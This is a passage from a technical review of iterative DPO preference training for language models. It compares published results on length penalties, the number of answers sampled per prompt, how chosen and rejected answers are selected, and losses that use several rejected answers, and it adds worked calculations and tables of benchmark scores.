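$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r + \alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where *r̂* is the ordinary DPO margin, lengths are in tokens and α is 0.02. Training pushes on a pair in proportion to one minus the σ term. At the start of a round, when *r̂* is zero, a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one gets a push of 0.12, and one 100 tokens shorter gets 0.88, about seven times as much. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of the first round, because top models on AlpacaEval average about 2,000 characters and theirs still wrote less. The benchmark thus helped to set the length they aimed for.

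The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results with and without each of these remedies.

| Model and remedy | Plain win rate | Length-controlled | Characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, round 4, ρ = 0 | 36.1% | 34.7% | 2,063 |
| Llama-3-8B, round 4, ρ = 0.1 | 35.4% | 35.5% | 2,005 |
| Llama-3-8B, round 4, ρ = 0.3 | 32.0% | 35.8% | 1,806 |
| OpenChat 7B, round 3, no penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 |
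| OpenChat 7B, round 3, iLR-DPO | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |
| Zephyr 7B, round 1, no penalty | 15.4% | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| Zephyr 7B, round 1, DICE's penalty | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| Zephyr 7B, round 1, double the penalty | 9.1% | 14.4% | 876 |

DICE's length penalty made the most difference relative to the gain from training. Without it, Zephyr barely improved on its starting length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. Doubling the penalty shortened answers to 876 characters and undid most of the improvement. A separate refinement, mixing in pairs from the original preference data, added little in this round. Even with both refinements, Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds.

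iLR-DPO raised the length-controlled rate by five points and MT-Bench to 7.02. Its Arena-Hard score of 20.7% was still below the 22.1% from a single unpenalised round.

The evidence for the quality-tier rule is weaker. The rule shortens answers, but the differences in length-controlled win rate are within the margin of error. These runs branch off only at round 4, after three rounds with the rule, so they can't show what four rounds without it would do. The version that also trained the judge needed a stronger rule. With ρ = 0 its answers reached 2,212 characters, and keeping them near 2,000 required ρ = 0.4.

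Shen and colleagues' changed objective, AIPO, works less directly. Let *s* be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, under the policy (*s_θ*) or the reference model (*s*_ref). Ordinary DPO uses the margin β(*s_θ* − *s*_ref), and AIPO replaces it with

$$\beta\big(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

It also adds a term that keeps the chosen answers from becoming less likely. The extra α strengthens the push when the reference model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and weakens it otherwise. Longer answers usually have lower probability, so the change mostly works against them, but only slightly. In Shen and colleagues' data, 100 extra tokens lower an answer's log-probability by about 27. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the starting push would be 0.47 for a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.53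 for one 100 tokens shorter.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO reached a plain win rate of 45.3% and a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, with answers averaging 1,977 characters. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 37.8% and 29.6%, with answers averaging 2,423 characters, so length still accounted for a good many of its wins. Shen and colleagues also applied the method to Mistral Large (123 billion parameters), which reached 70.8% and 67.8%. PairRM judged the answers throughout, so these results are little evidence about self-judging at that size.

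### What a length penalty leaves in place

Repeated preference training can amplify other features of style in the same way. In the main DPO set-up of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, the first cycle instilled a personality trait from a seed dataset. In later cycles, the chosen answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model. In one run, the average number of characters per sentence collapsed by the fourth cycle as the trait grew stronger, a change that a rule against long answers would not catch. The set-up used no judge, so the result shows only that a consistent preference can compound, whatever it favours.

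Penalising length can also make a model state more confidence in its answers while becoming less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, subtracting a penalty for every token. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs of each. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Over the same range, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

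Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words. Reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Shorter answers also leave less room to reason, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, though, so a developer who checked only that and the average length would have judged the penalty a success.

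Favouring short answers might also favour flattery. Across 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing personal conflicts in which they were at fault, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy didn't measurably increase in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind. None reported enough about other features of the trained model's answers to show that its method had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. Their own experiment didn't use repeated rounds of DPO, so we don't know how often this happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own judgements.

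## What happens when more answers are sampled per prompt

Most of the training loops described so far sampled between 4 and 16 answers per prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that under the usual pairing rule, the gains from sampling more answers soon run out, and win rates then tend to fall. This happens even though the best of 200 answers should be better than the best of five, and so should improve the training pairs.

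The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the base versions of both after ordinary fine-tuning on chat data. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and each model wrote between 5 and 200 answers to each one. ArmoRM, an external reward model, scored the answers, so the models did not judge their own work. Each run was a single round of DPO, with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

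As more answers were sampled per prompt, the base Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and fell with no clear trend. The win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the base Mistral model fell, while that of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose slightly and then fell.

### How far out the extremes lie

With more candidates, the chosen and rejected answers come from further out in the tails of the score distribution. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normal, the highest of n lies on average *m_n* standard deviations above the mean, where

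$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single score falls below *z*, so Φ(*z*)^(*n*−1) is the probability that all the other candidates' scores fall below *z*. By symmetry, the lowest score lies equally far below the mean. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on normal extremes, gives the approximation *m_n* ≈ (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴.

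The table sets these distances beside the length-controlled win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.8%.

| Candidates per prompt | Expected distance of best and worst from the mean | Win rate after training on best over worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.0% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 2 to 5 raised the win rate by 13 points, while increasing it from 5 to 20 added less than 2. Each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the three largest sample sizes all did worse than five candidates. Five is still a common choice. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same pairing rule and cites earlier evidence that five samples are enough for significant gains.

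### Seven positions and 21 pairings

To find out which end of the range caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues varied the two ends separately. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 200 scores. They then picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built one dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one. They trained all four models on each dataset, producing 84 models.

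The pairing that usually did best had its chosen answer at μ + 2σ and its rejected answer at μ − 2σ. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about three points higher than the usual rule with five candidates and five points higher than the usual rule applied to all 200. When the rejected answer was instead at μ + σ, much closer to the chosen one, the win rate was only 34.63%. None of the 21 pairings left a model worse than it was before training.

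A smaller set of runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used 400 candidates per prompt:

| Rejected answer | Chosen answer: highest score | Chosen answer: μ + 2σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

In Xiao and colleagues' results, when the highest-scoring answer is the chosen one, moving the rejected answer between μ − 2σ, μ − σ and the mean changes the score by about one point. The large losses come from rejecting the very lowest-scoring answer or one that scores nearly as high as the chosen answer. These figures support a looser conclusion than the paper's claim that a rejected answer at μ − 2σ is crucial.

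They also tried positions at three and four standard deviations from the mean and found them no different from the two extremes. This was almost inevitable, because the lowest of 200 normal scores lies on average 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the answer closest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ is usually the lowest-scoring one.

The fairest test of Xiao and colleagues' approach is the comparison between 42.0% and 49.1%, since both runs used 400 candidates and the same training code. Their comparison with earlier work also lists 48.2% for DPO with only five candidates, but that figure comes from a run by Meng and colleagues, who developed SimPO. Xiao and colleagues' own five-candidate run reached 45.2%. Sampling 80 times as many answers therefore gained 3.9 points over their own run and 0.9 over the other group's, and the smaller gain could easily be noise.

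### Why the lowest-scoring answer teaches little

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are broken, either cut off halfway or stuck repeating a phrase. If the judge always scores these lowest, a broken answer becomes the rejected one for 5% of prompts when 5 answers are sampled per prompt, and for 87% when 200 are sampled. Most of the training data then teaches the policy to avoid these rare failures. Even if it learned this perfectly, there would be no reason to expect the other 99% of its answers to improve.

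Broken answers are also easy to tell from good ones, so the policy soon learns to separate them. Once the DPO margin reaches 3, the pair's gradient weight is less than a tenth of what it was at the start. Meanwhile, most comparisons between good and ordinary answers, from which the model could learn more, have disappeared from the data.

The training losses are consistent with this. Xiao and colleagues tracked the loss on six datasets, all with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. Using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one gave the lowest loss but not the best win rate. Using the answer at μ + 2σ instead left the loss almost flat, presumably because the two answers were too similar to separate.

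Xiao and colleagues' own explanation is overfitting. They argue that the score gap between the best and worst answers grows roughly with the square root of log n, until the loss saturates and the training signal fades. But the DPO loss doesn't use the judge's scores, so a wide score gap can saturate it only if the policy can also easily tell the answers apart. The broken-answer account would explain why it can, but that account is a conjecture, because Xiao and colleagues don't report what the lowest-scoring answers looked like.

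A judge can therefore be good at finding the best answer and still build poor training pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) argues formally that DPO trains only on the pairs, and that a score that reliably selects good answers doesn't determine which pairs are formed.

### Why the highest-scoring answer can mislead

The same arithmetic applies to the chosen answer. Suppose 1% of answers contain a flaw, such as a confident false claim, that leads the judge to rate them above all others. The judge then chooses a flawed answer for 5% of prompts when there are five candidates per prompt, and for 87% when there are 200. Its overall accuracy hardly matters, because sampling more answers makes its rare mistakes more likely to enter the training set.

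*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward model leads to over-optimisation when n is large enough. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that the problem remains when performance is measured by win rate instead of average quality. Both papers propose modified selection rules that provably avoid over-optimisation.

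In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, though, using the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one did little measurable harm. With 200 candidates and the rejected answer at μ − 2σ, it gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.1%, compared with 48.2% for the answer at μ + 2σ. With 400 candidates, the figures were 49.1% and 50.7%, a difference within the noise. Moving the rejected answer up from the lowest score made a much larger difference. ArmoRM may rank top answers well, or AlpacaEval's evaluator may share some of its mistakes, in which case these win rates would not show the harm.

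### A rule that uses the extra samples

Under Xiao and colleagues' practical rule, the chosen answer is the best of all n candidates and the rejected answer is the worst of five picked at random. All four models improved overall as n rose from 5 to 200, with shrinking gains in some cases, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped slightly between 100 and 200. With Skywork as the reward model instead, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose and then levelled off.

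They describe the worst of five answers as an effective stand-in for the answer at μ − 2σ, but on average it scores well above that. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls below μ − 2σ for only about 11% of prompts. It would take about 27 samples for the expected lowest score to reach μ − 2σ. The rule probably works because the worst of five is an ordinary weak answer, and such answers all seem to work about equally well.

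### Whether the chosen or the rejected answer matters more

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the rejected answer is decisive. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and the quality of the rejected one matters little.

Pan and colleagues started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a model without preference training, and collected five answers to each prompt from a mixture of sources. A 27-billion-parameter reward model sorted the answers into five tiers, from best to worst. They then held one side of the preference pair fixed and varied the other. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

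| Tier of the answer that varies | Rejected answer varies, best always chosen | Chosen answer varies, worst always rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | – | 36.5% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | – |

Changing the chosen answer moved the result by almost eleven points, compared with three for changing the rejected answer. In another test, keeping the chosen answers identical and widening the quality gap with worse rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

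Their theoretical argument starts from the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, π_*w* and π_*l*. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Rejected answers enter the formula only through the ratio. Replacing bad answers with even worse ones mostly changes π_*l* for answers that are almost never chosen, so it may not change how the policy ranks good answers. But the independence assumption fails when a judge picks the best and worst answers from one batch, because the chosen answer then always has the higher score. The formula also describes an exact optimum, whereas with limited data, filling most pairs with broken answers leaves few examples from which the model can learn anything else.

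Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups tested different ranges. The worst tier in Pan and colleagues' data is the weakest of five answers, which is much closer to the lowest of five samples than to the lowest of 200. Across that range, Xiao and colleagues also found that the rejected answer made little difference. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rejecting a random answer worked about as well as rejecting the worst, which is consistent with the 48.2% that Xiao and colleagues got by rejecting an average answer. Both groups found that improving the chosen answer helps, at least up to μ + 2σ.

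The two studies differ more when the chosen and rejected answers have similar scores. In Xiao and colleagues' runs, using such close pairs removed most of the gain, whereas in Pan and colleagues' it lowered the result by three points. The source of the answers could explain this difference. Pan and colleagues' chosen answers came from other writers, some of them stronger than the model in training, so the model could gain from imitation alone. Fine-tuning on only the best answers gave a win rate of 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for a version of DPO that used the model's own current answers as the rejected ones. A model training on its own answers has much less to gain from imitation. Yuan and colleagues' model barely changed when they fine-tuned it on only its own top-graded answers.

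Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, take a third position, that the quality gap between the two answers drives learning. They also started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, and built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. Average performance over 11 benchmarks rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered only until it matched that of the trained model's own answers. Training on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model's answer was chosen over a 1.5-billion-parameter model's raised the average from 57.2% to 63.4%, about the same as training on a standard dataset that relied on far stronger models.

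These results also count against Pan and colleagues' view that the chosen answers set a ceiling. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two. The average number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 to 81. DPO had pushed the model towards more headings, far beyond the three in the chosen answers.

The choice of benchmark may explain part of the remaining conflict. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the chosen answer had a large effect on AlpacaEval results, but moving the chosen answer from the low tier to the best one raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by only about a point. Most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks also test knowledge, reasoning or coding rather than chat.

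The starting model also matters. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on a model's own answers with training on UltraFeedback's answers, which come from many other models. The ranking model PairRM labelled both sets. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr, before any preference training, gained only 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. After a round of training on UltraFeedback's answers, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers and later benefits more from good ones. Drawing 200 samples from a model that seldom writes a good answer may therefore achieve less than using a few answers from other models.

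### Picking pairs by more than the score

Instead of taking the two extremes, a developer can look for a pair whose answers differ in quality but in little else. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure this with the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}$$

Here Δ*r* is the judge's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, Δ*e* is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and Δ*p* is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs have the same Δ*r*, the one with half the Δ*e* + Δ*p* gets about twice the DCRM. Choosing pairs with a high DCRM would usually rule out broken answers, because they share little text with good ones.

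The DCRM selection method considers every pair among the n candidates and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at a length-controlled win rate of 12.6%. With five candidates, it reached 22.36% under the usual rule and 22.41% under the new method. Raising n from 5 to 8 brought the new method to 23.35%, a gain of 0.94 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the method raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% with the same five candidates.

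Huang and Goyal suspect that returns diminish because samples from a single model have limited variety. Order statistics alone would also predict a small gain, since three more candidates raise the expected best score only from 1.16 to 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The score gap contributes most of DCRM's benefit. Removing it lowered the win rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 14.8%, while removing the edit distance raised it to 24.0%.

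### If the model grades its own candidates

None of these experiments used self-given scores, and Xiao and colleagues name the need for a strong reward model as a limitation of their method. Extra samples help much less when the judge is weak. If scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the best-scoring of n answers is on average ρ*m_n* standard deviations better than the mean, where *m_n* is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With ρ = 0.3, picking from 200 candidates yields an answer 0.82 standard deviations above average, slightly less than a perfect judge would achieve by picking from three.

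The effect of the judge's biases grows at the same rate. In the earlier example, where the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.2 with length, sampling four candidates made the chosen answer about 160 characters longer than the rejected one. With 200 candidates, the gap would be about 440 characters, nearly three times as large.

Coarse grades also make it harder to tell many answers apart. Yuan and colleagues' model graded each answer from 0 to 5 three times, so the averages could take only 16 values. Among 200 candidates, at least 13 must share a grade, and the "best" answer is likely to be an arbitrary pick from a large tie. Positions such as μ + 2σ may also fall outside the scale. If a lenient judge's grades average 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, μ + 2σ is 5.1, above the maximum of 5. Grading 200 answers three times each also takes 600 evaluations per prompt, compared with 12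 in the original recipe.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compares selecting DPO prompts by the score gap between answers with selecting them by how much the reward model's preferences vary across pairs of answers to the same prompt. Selecting by score gap did worse with all three reward models tested, and the difference was largest with the smallest and least reliable one, which had 1 billion parameters. A large score gap from a weak reward model is therefore a poor sign that a prompt will be especially useful for training.

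A self-judging loop would also carry these mistakes into the next round's judge. When more answers are sampled, more of the chosen ones have full marks, and at that score Yuan and colleagues' starting model was barely better than chance at recognising the human favourite. Another option, which takes less computation, is to leave out the grades. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, using one answer from each and no judge. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 64.3%, whereas training with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2%.

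## What happens when each comparison uses many rejected answers

If each prompt has five candidate answers and only the best and worst are paired, the other three never reach the training data. The alternative is to compare the chosen answer with several rejected ones at once.

### One chosen answer against N rejected ones

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO from pairs to longer lists. It builds a ranking by picking one answer, then another from those that remain, and so on, with the odds of each pick proportional to *e* to the power of the answer's reward. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, needed only the first pick. The probability that the chosen answer *y_w* beats all *N* rejected answers is

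$$P(y_w \succ y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Their loss, S-DPO, replaces the reward with DPO's implicit reward, *s* = β log(π_θ/π_ref). For one prompt it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,s_i - s_w}\Big)$$

With *N* = 1, this is log(1 + *e*^(*s*₁−*s_w*)), which equals −log σ(*s_w* − *s*₁), the ordinary DPO loss. Differentiating the general form gives

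$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,(1-p_w)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)\Big], \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *p_w* is the model's implied probability that the chosen answer wins. The weights *q_i* form a softmax: they add up to 1, and a rejected answer with a higher implicit reward gets a larger share. Such an answer is "hard", and one that training has already pushed far down is "easy".

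At the start of a round every *s* is zero, so all the rejected answers get the same weight. Hard ones get more weight only once training has moved the policy. With *N* rejected answers, the factor 1 − *p_w* starts at *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.5 for one rejected answer and 0.94 for 15. Extra rejected answers can therefore at most double the initial push on the chosen answer.

There are two simpler ways to use the same data. One is to train on *N* separate DPO pairs that share a chosen answer. The other, a loss called DMPO, averages the rejected answers' implicit rewards and puts the average into the DPO formula. Suppose that partway through a round the chosen answer has *s* = 1, one hard rejected answer also has *s* = 1, and nine easy ones have *s* = −2. Leaving out β, and averaging over the ten separate pairs, the downward pushes are:

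| Loss | On the hard answer | On each easy answer | Hard answer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate DPO pairs | 0.050 | 0.005 | 54% |
| DMPO | 0.006 | 0.006 | 10% |
| S-DPO | 0.41 | 0.02 | 69% |

A higher learning rate can make up for a small push, but not for a poor split of that push among the rejected answers. The nine easy answers also raise DMPO's margin to 2.7, so its loss is already low for this prompt even though the policy can't yet separate the hard answer from the chosen one.

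S-DPO delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. With a gap of 3 between hard and easy answers, about 20 easy answers together carry as much weight as one hard answer. With 99 easy answers, the hard answer's share of the total weight falls to 17%.

Pushing down even one rejected answer may also cause problems. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that rejected answers already dominate the DPO loss, so training often fails to make the chosen answers more likely. Adding more rejected answers doesn't change the balance between chosen and rejected answers in the formula above, because the rejected answers' weights still sum to 1. In their own experiments, Chen, Tan and colleagues found that S-DPO raised the chosen answer's implicit reward more steadily than DPO did.

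### Replacing labelled pairs

If rejected answers are cheap and labels are expensive, extra rejected answers might stand in for labels. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, tested this on Mistral-7B. Their method, Self-Contrast, needs no preference labels and no judge:

1. Fine-tune the model on prompts that come with a good answer.
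2. Have it write 32 answers to each prompt, or 64 if the training will use 16 rejected answers.
3. Measure how similar each one is to the good answer, using an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. Drop the most similar 75%, since they may be good too. (On the safety dataset HH-RLHF, the team dropped only 25%.)
4. Pick rejected answers from the rest, and run ordinary DPO on separate pairs, with the dataset's good answer always chosen.

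The HH-RLHF column below is the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's.

| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat prompts | MT-Bench, Nectar prompts | HH-RLHF win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None after step 1 | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| 1 rejected answer, no filter | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| 1 rejected answer | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
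| 8 rejected answers | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| 16 rejected answers | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

On MT-Bench, the benefit flattens after eight rejected answers. It doesn't flatten on HH-RLHF, but there the evaluator is a reward model. In all three columns, filtering a single rejected answer added more than going from one filtered answer to 16. On Nectar, Self-Contrast was competitive with DPO trained on about three times as many labelled pairs. Using 16 rejected answers also creates 16 times as many pairs, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

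As Liu, Song and colleagues tightened their filter to keep only answers less similar to the good answer, more of the answers they kept were truly worse than it. But when the similarity cutoff fell below a certain point, the trained model got worse. Very dissimilar answers tend to be off-topic or too easy to tell apart from the good one, much like the broken answers that may fill the bottom of a batch of 200.

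Their theorem explains why the benefit should flatten. Treat the gradient from each chosen answer as random with variance σ₁², the gradient from each rejected answer as random with variance σ₂², and let ρ be their correlation. Define

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

One chosen answer with *m* rejected ones then estimates the ideal gradient at least as well as *l* labelled pairs, provided that

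$$l < \frac{1}{1-\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \ge \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \frac{1}{l} - 1}$$

With *m* rejected answers, the error variance is 1 − λ + λ/*m* times that of a single pair. Adding rejected answers shrinks only the last term, because the rest comes from having one chosen answer. Suppose ρ = 0 and rejected answers vary four times as much as chosen ones, so λ = 0.8. It then takes 3 rejected answers to match two labelled pairs, 6 to match three, and 16 to match four. No number of rejected answers can exceed the value of five pairs, which is the ceiling 1/(1 − λ) described in the paper's remark.

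The theorem covers only random variation. If the filter labels some good answers as rejected, more samples won't correct that error. The formula also treats the rejected answers as independent, which for large *m* is consistent only if ρ is close to zero.

### More rejected items, worse recommendations

The clearest evidence that extra rejected answers can do harm comes from recommendation, where the model reads a user's history and picks the next item from a short list. The rejected answers are titles that the user didn't choose next. On LastFM, a music dataset, Chen, Tan and colleagues saw accuracy keep improving as they raised the number of rejected items from 1 to 15. With three rejected items, S-DPO picked the right item 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for three separate DPO pairs and 63.4% for a single pair. The softmax in S-DPO therefore added little accuracy over separate pairs,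 but it takes less compute because the model processes the chosen item once instead of three times.

In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three losses on Llama 2 7B, with up to 19 rejected items per comparison. The third loss, MPPO, comes from work on chat models. The last column adds their remedy, DynamicPO.

| Loss | 1 rejected item | Best result | 19 rejected items | 19, with DynamicPO |
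| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMPO | 62.2% | 63.3% (with 3) | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| MPPO | – | 69.2% (with 5) | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| S-DPO | 63.9% | 67.5% (with 19) | 67.5% | 68.4% |

DMPO's accuracy dropped to 58.5% with 15 rejected items, while its training loss kept falling. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 2,495 cases, which gives a standard error of about one point, so DMPO's decline is much larger than sampling error would explain. MPPO's decline is less certain because it is only 2.7 points, and MPPO's score with 15 rejected items varied from 66.0% in one run to 67.5% in a repeat on different hardware.

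Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to dilution. At the first stage of DMPO training, only 6.3% of rejected items, or about one in a set of 15, were at least as likely under the model as the chosen item. By the last stage the share had risen to 7.6%. Training made the easy items less likely, but the hard ones stayed as hard or became harder. This matches the worked example, in which DMPO gives the hard answer no more weight than any easy one.

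DynamicPO changes which items count:

1. If the model gives any rejected items a higher likelihood than the chosen one, train only on those.
2. Otherwise, sort the rejected items into three clusters by likelihood and train on the top cluster.
3. Set β separately for each selected item, lower for those that are hard to tell from the chosen one, so that the policy can move further.

On average, the selection keeps 3.4 of 15 items. DynamicPO raised DMPO from 58.5% to 66.6% and added under 1% to training time. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the selection, which gave 65.9% on its own, while adjusting β alone gave 58.8%. Keeping only the three most likely rejected items gave 64.9%, which is good evidence for the dilution account. S-DPO gained the least from DynamicPO, as expected if its softmax already has part of the same effect.

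### How far this applies to open-ended answers

The arithmetic of dilution is the same for any kind of answer, so a loss that averages over many easy rejected answers should have the same weakness in chat. The numbers of rejected answers at which accuracy peaked probably don't apply to chat, because titles are only a few tokens long, these experiments used β = 1, and the rejected items weren't sampled from the policy. In a self-training loop, all the candidates come from one model and grow more alike over the rounds, so there may be fewer easy rejected answers to cause dilution.

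The labels differ even more, because in recommendation the user really did choose one item next, while an open-ended prompt can have several good answers. A rejected answer that the policy finds as likely as the chosen one may be just as good. DynamicPO and the softmax both concentrate training on those rejected answers, which helps when the labels are right but emphasises the mistakes when they are wrong. Hu and colleagues leave dialogue to future work and note that an existing rule for adjusting β, designed for text generation, lowered accuracy in their task.

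Results are similar for vision-language models. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to link a description to the right image rather than to several wrong ones. Results peaked at three wrong images, and using five lowered the score on one of three benchmarks. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with three wrong images picked at random did worse on average than ordinary DPO on text pairs alone, while picking them for variety and difficulty did slightly better.

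### Tests on general instructions

In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared using one rejected answer per prompt with using three, on Llama-3-8B. They used UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four answers rated by GPT-4. The MPPO loss has no reference model, and its reward for an answer is *p*, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the answer's tokens.

| Rejected answers | Loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
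| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, picked at random | −log σ(*p_w* − *p*₁) | 5.96 | 19.1% |
| Three, separate | −Σ log σ(*p_w* − *p_i*) | 5.84 | 5.1% |
| Three, merged | −log σ(3*p_w* − Σ*p_i*) | 6.16 | 21.6% |

The merged version did best, but only modestly. It also triples the margin inside σ, so the comparison changes the shape of the loss as well as the number of answers. The separate version's collapse on Arena-Hard is odd, because the two three-answer losses have identical gradients when all the *p* values are equal. If the chosen answer leads each of the others by 0.2, the gradients still point the same way, with a weight of 0.45 for the separate version and 0.35 for the merged one. That difference is probably too small to explain a gap of 16 points, so unstable training or a poorly suited learning rate seem more likely causes.

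A more direct test found no clear benefit. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, trained two base models on UltraFeedback's answers with DPO, with one chosen answer against several rejected ones, and with a set of chosen answers against a set of rejected ones:

| Model and benchmark | DPO | One against several | Set against set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
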